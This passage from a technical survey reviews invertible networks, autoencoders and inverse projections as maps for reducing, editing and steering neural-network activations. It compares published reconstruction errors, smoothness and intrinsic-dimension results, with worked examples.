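where σ is a nonlinear function. The decoder is linear, so each entry of the code stands for one fixed direction in activation space, given by a column of W_dec. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. A curved set of activations has no single coordinate here, and the code has to describe it with combinations of straight directions.

The linear decoder also determines what steering can do. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) changes the language of a model's output in four steps: encode the activation, add αw to the code, decode, and add back the residual. Written out, the result is

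a_new = ψ(c + αw) + a − ψ(c) = a + αW_dec w

The code c cancels, so this is linear steering, as with PCA and the affine inverse for kernel PCA. The nonlinear encoder helps find the direction but has no effect on the edit.

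## Invertible networks, which give an exact inverse but keep every dimension

Every layer of an invertible network has an exact inverse by design, so applying the inverses in reverse order recovers the input. An autoencoder has to learn its inverse, so the inverse's accuracy depends on training. But an invertible network's output must have as many dimensions as its input, so reducing the dimension of activations takes a further step, which makes the inverse less exact.

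### The coupling layer

The most common building block is the affine coupling layer, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016). It works in four steps:

1. Split the activation into two halves, p and q.
2. Pass p to the output unchanged.
3. Feed p into two neural networks, s and t, which each return as many numbers as q has.
4. Multiply each entry of q by the exponential of the matching entry of s(p), then add the matching entry of t(p).

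With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the new second half is

q′ = q ⊙ exp(s(p)) + t(p)

and the inverse is

q = (q′ − t(p)) ⊙ exp(−s(p))

Suppose p and q are single numbers, s(p) = log(1 + p²) and t(p) = −p². For the input (2, 3), the multiplier is 5 and the shift is −4, so the output is (2, 11). The inverse takes p = 2 from the output, computes the same multiplier and shift, and recovers q = (11 + 4)/5 = 3.

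Neither s nor t has an inverse here, since both give the same values for 2 and −2. Inverting the layer doesn't require inverting them, because p is still available and the inverse can compute s(p) and t(p) from it. Both can therefore be neural networks of any kind.

Each coupling layer leaves half the activation unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the halves. A stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear map (*Generative Models*, 2026). Coupling layers avoid this because the multiplier and shift depend nonlinearly on p.

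### Training by likelihood

Dinh and colleagues trained their network F to turn the data into a standard Gaussian cloud. A network trained this way is a normalising flow. Training maximises the average over the data of

log p(a) = log p_Z(F(a)) + log |det J(a)|

where p_Z is the Gaussian density and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F expands a small volume around a. In the example it is 5, because the layer stretches the second coordinate fivefold and leaves the first alone.

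Without the determinant, the network could score well by squeezing all the data towards the origin, where the Gaussian is densest. The second term penalises that squeezing. For example, if each data point is a single number, the data has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the network only multiplies by a constant, the best constant is 0.5, which brings the standard deviation to 1.

Computing the determinant of an arbitrary d × d matrix takes roughly d³ operations. A coupling layer's Jacobian is triangular, so its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s(p). The log-determinant of a stack of coupling layers is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

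This training pushes all d outputs towards the same variance, so it does not favour concentrating the important information in a few coordinates. To test what different outputs of their image model captured, Dinh and colleagues kept between 50% and 6.25% of them and replaced the rest with random noise. They concluded that the outputs described graphic properties more than high-level concepts.

### Continuous flows

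A continuous flow moves a point gradually instead of passing it through separate layers. A neural network v gives the velocity at each position and time, as in the definition in *FLOWR* (2025), a paper on designing molecules:

dx/dt = v(x, t), with x(0) = a

The output F(a) is the point's position at time 1. Following the same velocities back from there to time 0 inverts the flow. If v is smooth enough, two paths cannot merge, so every end point has exactly one starting point.

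A computer has to move the point in small steps, so the inverse is approximate. If v(x, t) = x, a point that starts at 1 should reach 2.718 at time 1. Two steps of length 0.5 take it to 2.25, and two steps back take it to 0.56 instead of 1. With 100 steps each way, it returns to 0.99.

Training a continuous flow by likelihood requires simulating these paths, which *Flow Matching Ergodic Coverage* (2025) says can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Flow matching avoids the simulation by drawing a noise point x₀ and a data point x₁, picking a point on the straight line between them, and training v to predict x₁ − x₀ there. The trained flow turns noise into data, and running it backwards turns data into noise. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) and *UniSteer* (2026) use learned flows to steer language models.

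### When the exact inverse fails numerically

In principle, the inverse of a coupling layer is exact for every activation, however far the activation is from the training data. In practice, rounding errors can grow until the inverse is useless. If a layer multiplies a value by 0.1, its inverse multiplies any rounding error in that value by 10. Inverting seven such layers in a row multiplies the error by 10 million, enough to make all of the roughly seven significant digits in a standard 32-bit floating-point number unreliable.

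In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) found this problem in Glow, an image flow built from coupling layers. They ran images from several datasets forward and back through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They did the same with Residual Flow, whose design limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances.

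| Images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, mean error on the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 25% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | – | 0.002–0.017 |

Glow was far more accurate on familiar images but failed completely on many unfamiliar ones. Behrmann and colleagues proved that the inverse can magnify errors only up to a fixed limit if coupling layers just shift part of their input, but that there is no such limit if the layers also scale it. Keeping the scaling factors between 0.5 and 1 made their networks more stable, though it doesn't guarantee stability.

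Steering often produces unfamiliar activations, so these failures matter for editing. An easy way to detect them before editing each activation is to run it through the network and back and compare the result with the original.

### Setting coordinates aside

To reduce the dimension, split the output F(a) into k coordinates to keep, z, and d − k leftover coordinates, w. The simplest method replaces w with zeros before inverting:

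φ(a) = z

ψ(z) = F⁻¹(z, 0)

Without its scaling, the earlier coupling layer is F(p, q) = (p, q − p²). If we keep only the first output coordinate and set the second to zero before inverting, points on the parabola q = p² are recovered exactly, because their second output coordinate is already zero. The point (1, 1.5) maps to (1, 0.5), so dropping the 0.5 returns (1, 1), with a residual of (0, 0.5). Every point with p = 1 returns to (1, 1), and no continuous reduction can avoid collisions of this kind.

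Despite this loss, the maps have an advantage over an ordinary autoencoder. Applying F to F⁻¹(z, 0) gives (z, 0) again, so φ(ψ(z)) = z for every z, as with PCA. Any coordinates an editor chooses therefore have an exact pre-image, apart from rounding.

An editor who has the original activation can also keep its leftover coordinates and compute

a_new = F⁻¹(z′, w)

The result has exactly the coordinates z′, whereas adding the residual to an autoencoder's output can shift the coordinates away from z′. In the example, changing z from 1 to 2 moves (1, 1.5) to (2, 4.5), which is still 0.5 above the parabola. With real activations, though, the old w may not fit well with the new z.

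Botteghi, Glas and Brune (2026), in *Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems*, trained coupling layers to reconstruct physical simulations after setting the leftover coordinates to zero. One test used Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, with 256 numbers per snapshot. The error of ordinary autoencoders stopped falling at about five coordinates, while the invertible network's error kept falling with more. Botteghi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the ordinary encoders losing information that extra coordinates can't recover.

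The linear method, a close relative of PCA, did worse than the autoencoders below 50 coordinates but better than all of them above 100. The invertible network therefore had an advantage only for strong reductions, which are also the ones an editor is likely to want.

### The pseudo-invertible encoder

A network can make its leftover coordinates small by bending the data until it is flat in those directions, or by just shrinking those directions. Shrinking achieves nothing, because the inverse has to expand them again. Behrmann and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained Glow to map points in a plane almost onto a line. The inverse sent some points far outside the data. Adding the likelihood loss with a weight of only 10⁻⁸ stopped this.

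The pseudo-invertible encoder, from Beitler, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021), in *PIE*, builds likelihood into its training. Instead of requiring w to be zero, it requires w to be close to a function of the kept coordinates, g(z). Training maximises

log p(z) + log N(w; g(z), ε²) + log |det J|

where p(z) is a standard Gaussian density and N is a Gaussian density with mean g(z) and variance ε² in each coordinate. The determinant penalises shrinking. The inverse map is ψ(z) = F⁻¹(z, g(z)), and training needs no reconstruction loss.

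A smaller variance ε² increases the penalty on leftover coordinates that deviate from g(z). A coordinate 0.5 away from g(z) adds a penalty of 12.5 when ε² = 0.01 but only 0.125 when ε² = 1. With ε² = 1 and g(z) = 0, the model is an ordinary normalising flow.

Beitler and colleagues tested the encoder only on handwritten digits, which it reduced from 784 numbers to 10 in several stages. It could not reconstruct the digits with ε² = 1, but did better at 0.1 and 0.01. Points on a straight line between two digits' coordinates also decoded to fairly accurate digits. When ε² was too low, however, coordinates drawn at random from the Gaussian decoded to fuzzy images.

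They judged the reconstructions from pictures and did not report the reconstruction error. Their only numerical comparison was of the sharpness of generated images, which scored 0.49 for their model, 0.08 for a variational autoencoder and 0.18 for real digits. They interpret this as favoring their model, but the variational autoencoder's score is closer to that of the real digits. Spurious edges can also raise an image's score.

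### i-ML-Enc

*Invertible Manifold Learning for Dimension Reduction* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a network, i-ML-Enc, that reduces dimension in two stages. The first stage passes the data through layers of equal width. Each layer multiplies its input by a square matrix and then applies a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. The inverse undoes these two operations in reverse order. In the second stage, a final linear layer reduces the first stage's output to the target dimension.

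Several losses shape the equal-width layers:

- An orthogonality loss keeps each matrix close to a rotation or reflection, which makes it easy to invert and stops it from stretching distances.
- A padding loss penalises the absolute values of the last coordinates, and the number of penalised coordinates grows from layer to layer.
- A local distance loss keeps the distance between neighbouring points the same before and after the mapping, and a second distance loss pushes apart points that are not neighbours.

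Li and colleagues tested i-ML-Enc on artificial shapes and on images of digits, clothing and objects. On handwritten digits, its reconstruction error was about 0.04, compared with 0.40 to 0.53 for three autoencoders. But they measured its error by inverting the equal-width layers, before the final reduction to 10 coordinates, while the autoencoders had to reconstruct from their reduced coordinates. The comparison therefore doesn't show that i-ML-Enc reconstructs images better from 10 coordinates.

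The digits still occupied about 125 dimensions just before the final layer. The table shows how this number and the reconstruction error changed as Li and colleagues added losses.

| Losses on the equal-width layers | Dimensions in use, out of 784 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality only | 716 | 0.006 |
| Orthogonality and distance | 361 | 0.034 |
| Orthogonality, distance and padding | 125 | 0.046 |

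Reconstruction got worse as the digits occupied fewer dimensions. With orthogonality alone, the network barely changed the data, and the final layer did all of the reduction.

A linear map from 125 dimensions to 10 discards most of the directions, and no formula can recover them. The 10 coordinates are still useful for analysis. A linear classifier identified 93.2% of digits from them, compared with 95.8% from the full-width output. Editing is safer in the full-width output because its inverse is available.

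Li and colleagues moved in a straight line from one image's representation to a neighbour's and inverted the points in between. The resulting images changed more smoothly than averages of the two images' pixels and had fewer overlapping outlines, but they contained more noise. They became less reliable as the original images got further apart and the datasets more complex.

### An early use on hidden representations

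Esser, Rombach and Ommer applied invertible networks to the activations of other networks in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020). They left the original network unchanged and trained a flow, built from coupling layers, to translate one layer's activations into groups of coordinates called factors. Each factor represented one concept, such as the colour of a digit, except for a residual factor that held everything else.

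They defined each concept by pairs of images that shared it. For a pair with activations a and b, the loss for the shared factor F included

‖T(b)_F − ρ T(a)_F‖² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is a chosen correlation between 0 and 1. This pulled the shared factor of the two images together, while the other terms of the loss treated the remaining factors as independent.

In one experiment, they combined the animal factor from one photograph with the residual factor from another. The decoded image showed the kind of animal in the first photograph, looking in the same direction as the animal in the second. In another experiment, they changed one factor at a time in a digit classifier and ran the rest of the network. The predictions changed with the digit factor but hardly with the colour factor. This could also happen if the colour factor had failed to capture colour, but their swaps of digit colours in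 an autoencoder suggest that the method could isolate it.

Esser and colleagues also computed difference-of-means vectors, as in linear steering, but added them in T's output space and then inverted T, which traced curves through the original activations. Images decoded along these curves lacked the ghostly overlaps seen along straight lines in the original space. But adding a beard to a face also changed the person's apparent gender in three of four examples, because beards and gender were correlated in the data, and following the curve of the data doesn't remove such correlations.

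Their experiments all used image networks, with activations of up to 2,048 numbers. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* describes a similar setup for text, in which a flow maps the sentence vector of a frozen language autoencoder into a Gaussian space for editing and then maps it back.

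## How the methods compare

The papers that proposed these methods used different data and error measures, so the figures in the last four sections can't be used to rank the methods. A few studies have run several methods on the same data. They used images, motion sensor readings and synthetic points, nearly always reduced to two dimensions, and none used language model activations.

### What the studies measure

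Forward error applies when φ is trained to copy positions from another method, such as t-SNE. It is the average of ‖φ(a) − z*‖² over held-out points, where z* is the position to copy. A low value means that φ reproduces the original chart closely, including any mistakes in it.

Reconstruction error is the average squared residual, ‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖². Studies of inverse maps often give ψ the original position z* instead of φ(a), which keeps the errors of φ out of the result. Someone editing a new activation has no z*, so the error of the full round trip is more relevant. It must also be measured on held-out points, because radial basis functions have zero error on their training points by construction, however badly they do elsewhere.

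Smoothness is about how fast the output of ψ changes as the coordinates move. Espadoto and colleagues introduced gradient maps to show this. For a position y on a chart whose pixels have width w and height h, they compute

D_x = (ψ(y + (w, 0)) − ψ(y − (w, 0))) / 2w

D_y = (ψ(y + (0, h)) − ψ(y − (0, h))) / 2h

D = √(‖D_x‖² + ‖D_y‖²)

and colour the pixel according to D. A bright pixel marks a place where a small step on the chart makes a large jump in the data space.

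The gradient can show differences that reconstruction error doesn't. For example, the two autoencoders in the section on autoencoders both reproduce a quarter circle perfectly, one with coordinate t and the other with t². The first has a gradient of 1.57 everywhere, while the second has a gradient that falls from 7.85 where its coordinate is 0.01 to 0.79 at the far end.

A low gradient doesn't by itself show that an inverse is good, since an inverse that always returned the average activation would have a gradient of zero. The gradient also depends on the scale of the coordinates, since stretching the chart to twice its size halves D. D is therefore only safe for comparing inverses on the same chart.

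The same calculation works at any single position with 20 coordinates, although the results can't be shown on a coloured chart. It takes two evaluations of ψ per coordinate, or 40 in all.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a small patch of points varies. Wang and Telea estimate it by running PCA on each point's 120 nearest neighbours, counting the components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and averaging the counts over all points.

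The last measurement is the time per point after training. Espadoto and colleagues' NNInv inverted a point in under 10 milliseconds in a web browser on a laptop. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10 milliseconds per token, so inverting one point per token at that speed could double its running time. NNInv would be much faster on a graphics processor.

### Why reconstruction error misses the gaps

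Suppose every data point, whether for training or testing, has a coordinate that is a multiple of 0.1. Replace ψ(t) with

ψ(t) + 5 sin(10πt) u

where u is any vector of length 1. The sine is zero at every multiple of 0.1, so all the reconstruction errors stay exactly the same. But at t = 0.05, halfway between two data points, the output has moved by 5.

Real data are less regular, and some held-out points fall into small gaps between training points. But held-out points come from the same source as the training points, so they mostly land in the same dense regions and leave the same large gaps untested. An edit that moves an activation towards another cluster can easily end in one of these large gaps.

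When the reduced space has more coordinates, more of it contains no training data. For example, cutting each of 20 coordinates in half divides the space into 1,048,576 boxes, and a training set of 2,000 activations can occupy at most 0.2% of them.

Since there is no true answer in a gap, the available checks are indirect: the gradient, the reverse round trip φ(ψ(z)), and running another model on the output. Espadoto and colleagues used the third check. They trained nine classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then sent every pixel of a chart through ψ and counted how many classifiers agreed. On the UMAP chart, the two digits were far apart, but the classifiers disagreed about the space between them. On the t-SNE chart, the digits were closer together and the boundary was sharp. A wide gap makes a chart easier to read, but an edit that moves a point from one class to the other has to cross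 it.

### Two networks or one autoencoder?

An inverse can be a separate network, like NNInv, or half of an autoencoder. Dennig, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections*, compared three ways to copy a t-SNE chart and invert it:

- Two separate networks, one from data points to t-SNE positions and the other from positions back to data points.
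- An autoencoder whose loss adds 0.5 × ‖φ(a) − z*‖² to the reconstruction error.
- A variational autoencoder with a similar position term, plus a penalty with weight β = 0.1 that pulls each point's distribution towards a standard Gaussian.

The comparison covers four datasets: 180 artificial points in three dimensions (Rings), 10,299 recordings from phone motion sensors, 70,000 handwritten digits and 70,000 images of clothing. Each method ran ten times on each dataset, each time training on a different random 80% of the points. Every input dimension and every coordinate was rescaled to the same variance. The table gives average squared errors on the test points.

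| Data | Map | Separate networks | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Forward | 0.119 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Motion sensors | Forward | 0.037 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Digits | Forward | 0.039 | 0.074 | 0.053 |
| Clothing | Forward | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Rings | Inverse | 0.228 | 0.033 | 0.118 |
| Motion sensors | Inverse | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.420 |
| Digits | Inverse | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.847 |
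| Clothing | Inverse | 0.459 | 0.525 | 0.556 |

With this scaling, an inverse that always returned the average data point would have an error of about 1, or slightly less on the digits because some pixels are always blank. So an error of 0.720 means two coordinates recovered only about a quarter of the variation. The scaling probably makes the digit reconstructions look worse than they are, because a rarely lit pixel at the edge counts as much as one in the middle.

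Dennig and colleagues conclude that separate networks are generally more accurate. Their advantage is clearest for the forward map, where they had the lowest error on the three larger datasets. The evidence on the inverse map is mixed. On the digits, the separate networks and the autoencoder differed by 0.024, less than the standard deviation of the autoencoder's ten runs (0.052). On the motion data, the autoencoder led by 0.041, several times the standard deviation. On Rings, the autoencoder's error was one seventh that of the separate networks.

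The autoencoder had the better inverse on the two smaller datasets and the separate networks on the two larger ones. Size may partly explain this, since Espadoto and colleagues warn that NNInv does worse with fewer than 500 training examples, and Rings has 144. The datasets also contain different kinds of data, so this pattern is weak evidence about activations. The steering datasets in earlier sections, with roughly 800 to 2,000 training activations, are between Rings and the motion data in size.

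The test is also easier than placing a new activation, because the test points helped shape the chart. Computing the forward error requires a t-SNE position for each of them, so the t-SNE run must have included them.

The variational autoencoder had the lowest average gradients on all three larger datasets, while the plain autoencoder was smoothest on Rings. Dennig and colleagues generally attribute smoother inverses to joint training, but also report that the separate networks had smoother maps and lower peak gradients than the plain autoencoder on the larger datasets. The variational autoencoder's smoothness on those datasets more likely comes from its noise and its Gaussian penalty, which a larger β strengthens.

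This smoothness has drawbacks. Along a line between types of clothing, one of the variational autoencoder's images showed a shirt with the shadow of a boot. Dennig and colleagues also ran a classifier on each inverse's output across the whole chart. On the larger datasets, the variational autoencoder gave less precise borders between classes and more misclassifications. The plain autoencoder had an odd patch in one corner of the clothing chart, which averaging over test points would not have revealed.

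The separate networks took longest to train, but inference times differed little, ranging from 0.01 to 0.04 seconds across all designs and datasets.

Dennig and Keim (2025) found a similar trade-off in *DE-VAE*, which uses a different variational design. Its encoder copies a UMAP or t-SNE position and adds a Gaussian spread around it, and the loss rewards a wider spread. The reconstruction loss was 2–9% higher than that of an autoencoder without the spread on three image datasets, but almost the same on the motion data. DE-VAE also estimates the uncertainty of each point's position, which a plain autoencoder doesn't do.

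*Autoencoder-based regularization methods for parametric and inverse projections* (Dennig, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six datasets, charts from both t-SNE and UMAP, and three kinds of regularisation. Its conclusion is more favourable to autoencoders. They matched separate networks closely in reconstruction and forward accuracy, and were better at generating samples unlike the training data. The Gaussian penalty worked particularly well. For editing, the ability to generate such samples matters more than a small difference in reconstruction error, though any judgement of that ability depends heavily on the test used.

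### How much of the space an inverse can reach

Wang and Telea (2024) used intrinsic dimension to measure how much of the data space an inverse covers. They tested NNInv, SSNP (the autoencoder with cluster labels) and DeepView, a version of UMAP that also takes a classifier's output into account. The handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 53. Projecting them to two coordinates and back reduced this to 3.9 with NNInv, 2.0 with SSNP and 6.0 with DeepView.

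They then inverted a grid of 500 × 500 pixels. For NNInv and SSNP, the dimension was exactly 2 almost everywhere. For DeepView, it reached 9 in places, because the surface bends so sharply that a coarse patch of it appears to have more dimensions than it does. When they zoomed in on those places with a finer grid, the dimension there was also close to 2.

In *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea extended the test to iLAMP, radial basis functions and iMDS. iMDS inverts multidimensional scaling by estimating each data point from its distances to randomly chosen training points. They also changed the rule to count only directions with at least 1% of the variance each, because iLAMP could have 85% of its variance in two directions and need over 500 more to reach 95%. This reduced the estimate for the digits themselves from 53 to 20, so the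 exact values depend heavily on the rule.

| Inverse | Error on the fitted digits | Dimension after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| SSNP | 0.053 | 2.5 |
| NNInv | 0.037 | 4.7 |
| DeepView | 0.029 | 7.6 |
| Radial basis functions | 0 | 20 |
| iLAMP | 0 | 20 |
| iMDS | 619,000 | 28.7 |

Two methods had zero error only because they reproduce their training points, which is also why their intrinsic dimension matches that of the data. Between those points, their surfaces were similar to those of the other methods. iMDS had the highest dimension because its random sampling adds noise, and its digits were unrecognisable. A high intrinsic dimension is therefore useful only when the error is also low.

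### Why k coordinates give at most k dimensions

These results follow from a general fact about smooth maps. Near any position z, a smooth inverse is almost linear:

ψ(z + h) ≈ ψ(z) + J h

Here h is a small change in the coordinates and J is the d × k matrix of derivatives. The product J h is a weighted sum of the k columns of J, so small edits can move the output in at most k independent directions.

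The whole output has the same limit. A cube with sides of length 1 in the reduced space can be divided into (1/ε)ᵏ small cubes with sides of length ε. If ψ stretches distances by at most a factor L, it sends each small cube into a ball of radius L√k ε, so the number of balls needed to cover the output grows no faster than (1/ε)ᵏ as ε shrinks. For a region with m dimensions, that number grows like (1/ε)ᵐ, so m can't exceed k. With two coordinates, for example, halving ε means at most four times as many balls, while a solid three-dimensional region would need eight times as many.

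This argument needs more than continuity. Wang and Telea point to the space-filling curve that Giuseppe Peano described in 1890, which is continuous, has a single coordinate and passes through every point of a square. It does this by stretching distances without limit at ever smaller scales. The usual neural networks can't do this, because their stretching is limited on any bounded region. iLAMP can jump between patches, but each patch is linear, so stretching is limited within each one too.

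### An edit with 20 coordinates

Raval and colleagues kept 20 coordinates, so for activations with 2,048 entries, the output of ψ lies on a surface with at most 20 dimensions. From any point on that surface, a small edit can move in at most 20 of the 2,048 independent directions. If the desired change were in a random direction, the best available edit would capture about 1% of its squared length, or about a tenth of its length.

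Useful changes are structured, and a good φ has coordinates that describe how the activations vary. On a curved surface, the 20 directions can also differ from point to point, whereas PCA uses the same 20 everywhere.

Adding the residual back does not give the editor more control. The edited activation is

a_new = ψ(z′) + a − ψ(φ(a))

For a given a, the last two terms are fixed, so the possible results form the same 20-dimensional surface, shifted to pass through a. Each activation has its own residual, so the results from different activations can together fill the whole space.

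An editor with 20 coordinates to change may get fewer than 20 noticeably different effects. Wang and Telea varied the number of coordinates from 2 to 25 for UMAP with NNInv and for SSNP. Reconstruction error fell as they added coordinates, but the dimension of the reconstructed data levelled off at around 10 to 20 coordinates for NNInv and only about 5 for SSNP. An editor can check for this by measuring the intrinsic dimension of ψ's output or by finding how many directions in J are large enough to matter.

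### Smooth inverses and accurate ones

In Wang and Telea's tests, the smoothest inverses fitted the data least closely. NNInv and SSNP gave smooth surfaces that missed many data points. DeepView's surface came closer to the data but was crumpled. iLAMP's surface passed through every training point but broke into facets with sharp creases. Radial basis functions also fitted the training points exactly, and their surface was fairly smooth except close to those points.

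Some of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose two training activations are 5 apart, but a chart places them 0.01 apart. The output of an inverse that reproduces both must change by 5 while its input changes by 0.01, so its gradient must reach at least 500 somewhere between them. A smoother inverse can't reproduce both exactly. The choice of φ therefore limits how accurate and smooth any ψ can be at once.

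A rough inverse can also mislead someone who only wants to examine a network. Logistic regression divides its input space with a flat boundary, but the charts made with DeepView and iLAMP showed jagged, complicated borders because the surfaces these methods produced in that space were rough. Smooth surfaces can still miss regions of the space. In the extended study, one class of a decision tree occupied two separate regions of a three-dimensional space, and none of the six charts showed both.

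Wang and Telea recommend the smoother inverses for charts of this kind. The case for smoothness is even stronger when the editor adds the residual back. The formula for a_new then uses only the difference between two outputs of ψ, so an error that is the same at both positions cancels. The edit's accuracy depends on whether ψ's output changes by the right amount in the right direction, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

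Preserving distances exactly can require on the order of k² coordinates for a manifold with only k dimensions, as Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*. For a 20-dimensional manifold, that could mean hundreds of coordinates.

### The method families side by side

In the table, n is the number of training activations, and work means the computation needed for one new activation after fitting. The last column gives data only from the tests described so far, so it doesn't cover every use of each method.

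| Family | New activations | Inverse | Round trip | What it preserves | Work | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Formula | Formula | Exact only on a flat sheet | Variance along straight directions | About kd multiplications per map | Language models, as a first step (Oozeer and colleagues) |
| Isomap, locally linear embedding, Laplacian eigenmaps, diffusion maps | Weighted sum over training points | Added afterwards, such as radial basis functions | Exact at training points if the inverse interpolates | Neighbourhoods, path lengths or random-walk distances | Grows with n | Images |
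| t-SNE and UMAP | Short optimisation or a trained network | Separate network, interpolation or decoder | Approximate | Mainly neighbourhoods | One pass per network if both maps are networks | Images, motion sensors |
| Kernel PCA | Formula | Search, regression, weighted average or affine map | Usually approximate | Variance after a nonlinear transformation | About nd multiplications for the forward map | Language models (Raval and colleagues) |
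| Plain autoencoder | Encoder | Decoder | Approximate | No particular arrangement | One pass per network | Images, motion sensors, cells |
| Autoencoder with a position or distance loss | Encoder | Decoder | Approximate | The positions or distances in the loss | One pass per network | Language models (Oozeer and colleagues); images (Duque and colleagues) |
| Invertible network | Network | Same network in reverse | Exact at full width, apart from rounding; approximate after dropping coordinates | All information at full width; the arrangement depends on the loss | A pass through a full-width network | Image networks (Esser and colleagues); learned flows on language models (*UniSteer*) |

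Of these families, only PCA and invertible networks guarantee an exact pre-image for any coordinates the editor chooses.

### From pictures to activations

The limit on dimension and the argument about gaps apply to activations as much as to images, because they depend only on the map. The same is true of the conflict between fitting two distant points exactly and changing slowly between them. The measured errors may not carry over from images to activations.

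Errors can vary greatly even between sets of images. NNInv had produced recognisable handwritten digits, but it did worse when *ShapDBM* (2026) used it to reconstruct colour photographs from two coordinates. With photographs of house numbers, NNInv recovered the colours well but often got the shapes wrong, and in one case a 2 became a 3. With four classes from CIFAR, a set of small photographs of animals and objects, the results didn't resemble the originals at all.

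The choice of distances also affected what the reconstructions preserved. *ShapDBM* made a second chart from Shapley values, which measure how much each part of an input contributed to a classifier's output. Reconstructions of house numbers from this chart had duller colours but better shapes, probably because the ordinary chart grouped images by colour, while the classifier relied more on shape. Distances based on a language model's outputs might involve a similar trade-off.

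The number of coordinates also affects the comparison. With two coordinates, most of the error comes from the compression itself, which hides differences between inverses. The ranking can also change with more coordinates, as Sainburg and colleagues found for UMAP. Someone who used two-dimensional charts to pick a method for 20 coordinates could therefore pick the wrong one.

Putting a reconstructed activation back into the network and measuring how much the output changes is a better test than squared error. A small error could change the output a lot if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on, and a large one might change it very little.

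Ranking the methods for steering would require fitting them to the same activations with the same k, then comparing the network's outputs after unedited round trips and after edits of equal strength. Holding out whole topics or clusters would be a harder test than holding out random prompts, and would better match what happens when an edit moves an activation into a gap in the training data.

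## Using the maps to examine activations

The two maps are also useful for examining a network without steering it. The inverse map ψ produces points between the data points, and running the network on them shows what it does there. The derivatives of either map can be used to measure lengths along a curved surface, which gives a way to test whether activations lie on one.

### Decision maps

A decision map colours each pixel of a chart according to the classifier's output for the point that ψ returns there. In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) also use the real data points that land in a pixel. They add points from ψ only if there are too few, and make the pixel paler where the labels disagree. To map a network's activations instead of its inputs, one runs the points through only the layers after the activation.

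Rodrigues and colleagues tested 28 projections on four classifiers that could tell T-shirts from ankle boots almost perfectly. A flat boundary can separate these two classes, so a good map should show two solid areas with a smooth border. t-SNE and UMAP produced maps close to this, while random projections broke the areas into fragments. With most projections, the map hardly changed from one classifier to another, so much of its appearance came from the projection.

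When the maps included all ten types of clothing, they had many small islands of one colour inside another. To find out whether these came from the classifier's mistakes, Rodrigues and colleagues marked each misclassified test image with a white dot. Some islands had no dots. The map alone doesn't show whether the classifier correctly separated similar images there or the projection put an image among others that it doesn't resemble.

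The projection can make an accurate classifier look poor. In *ShapDBM*, a classifier labelled 95.3% of house numbers correctly, but only 25.3% of the images landed on a map pixel whose colour matched the classifier's label for them. Projecting Shapley values instead of the images' pixel values raised this to 85.4%, though it lowered the match rate on handwritten digits and on the four CIFAR classes.

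The better map had three separate areas for the digit 3, which held light, grey and dark digits. It also split the digit 7 by brightness. *ShapDBM* followed up by retraining the classifier with a filter that reduced the 3s and 7s to their edges, and accuracy rose by 1.3%. An earlier study that filtered every digit had gained 0.65%. However, choosing which images to filter requires knowing their labels, so the gain would be misleading if the test images were filtered the same way.

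Since ψ produces only a surface, the borders on a map are where that surface crosses the classifier's true boundary. Wang and Telea could see both the surface and the true boundary for flower measurements with three features. The maps correctly showed which classifiers had smooth boundaries, even though each map left out most of the boundary. Wang and colleagues used LCIP to move the surface through a three-dimensional dataset, which changed the decision map. One network can therefore have many different decision maps, each accurate for the points it covers.

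*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) proposes checking individual pixels. A pixel near a data point's position should decode to something near that data point, and a pixel near a border on the map to something near the true boundary.

### DeepView

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, use the network's outputs to decide which points belong together. They divide the straight line between two inputs x and y into short steps, p₀ to pₙ, and add up the changes along it:

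d(x, y) = Σᵢ [(1 − λ) D(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ ‖pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁‖]

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. Two pictures of ships are further apart if the network's prediction changes to "car" and back along the line between them. UMAP then makes a chart from these distances, and a radial basis function network maps positions on the chart back to images.

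Schulz and colleagues tested both maps on 300 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and a classifier with 91.7% accuracy. Predicting the classifier's label from an image's nearest neighbours on the chart worked for 96.3% of the images, compared with 18.3% when UMAP used ordinary distances. The distances behind the higher figure already include the classifier's outputs, so some of this agreement is built in. The test of the inverse map is more informative. The classifier gave a reconstructed image the same label as the original for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse. For the other images the figure was only 83.3%, so the chart had the wrong colour at about one in six of their positions.

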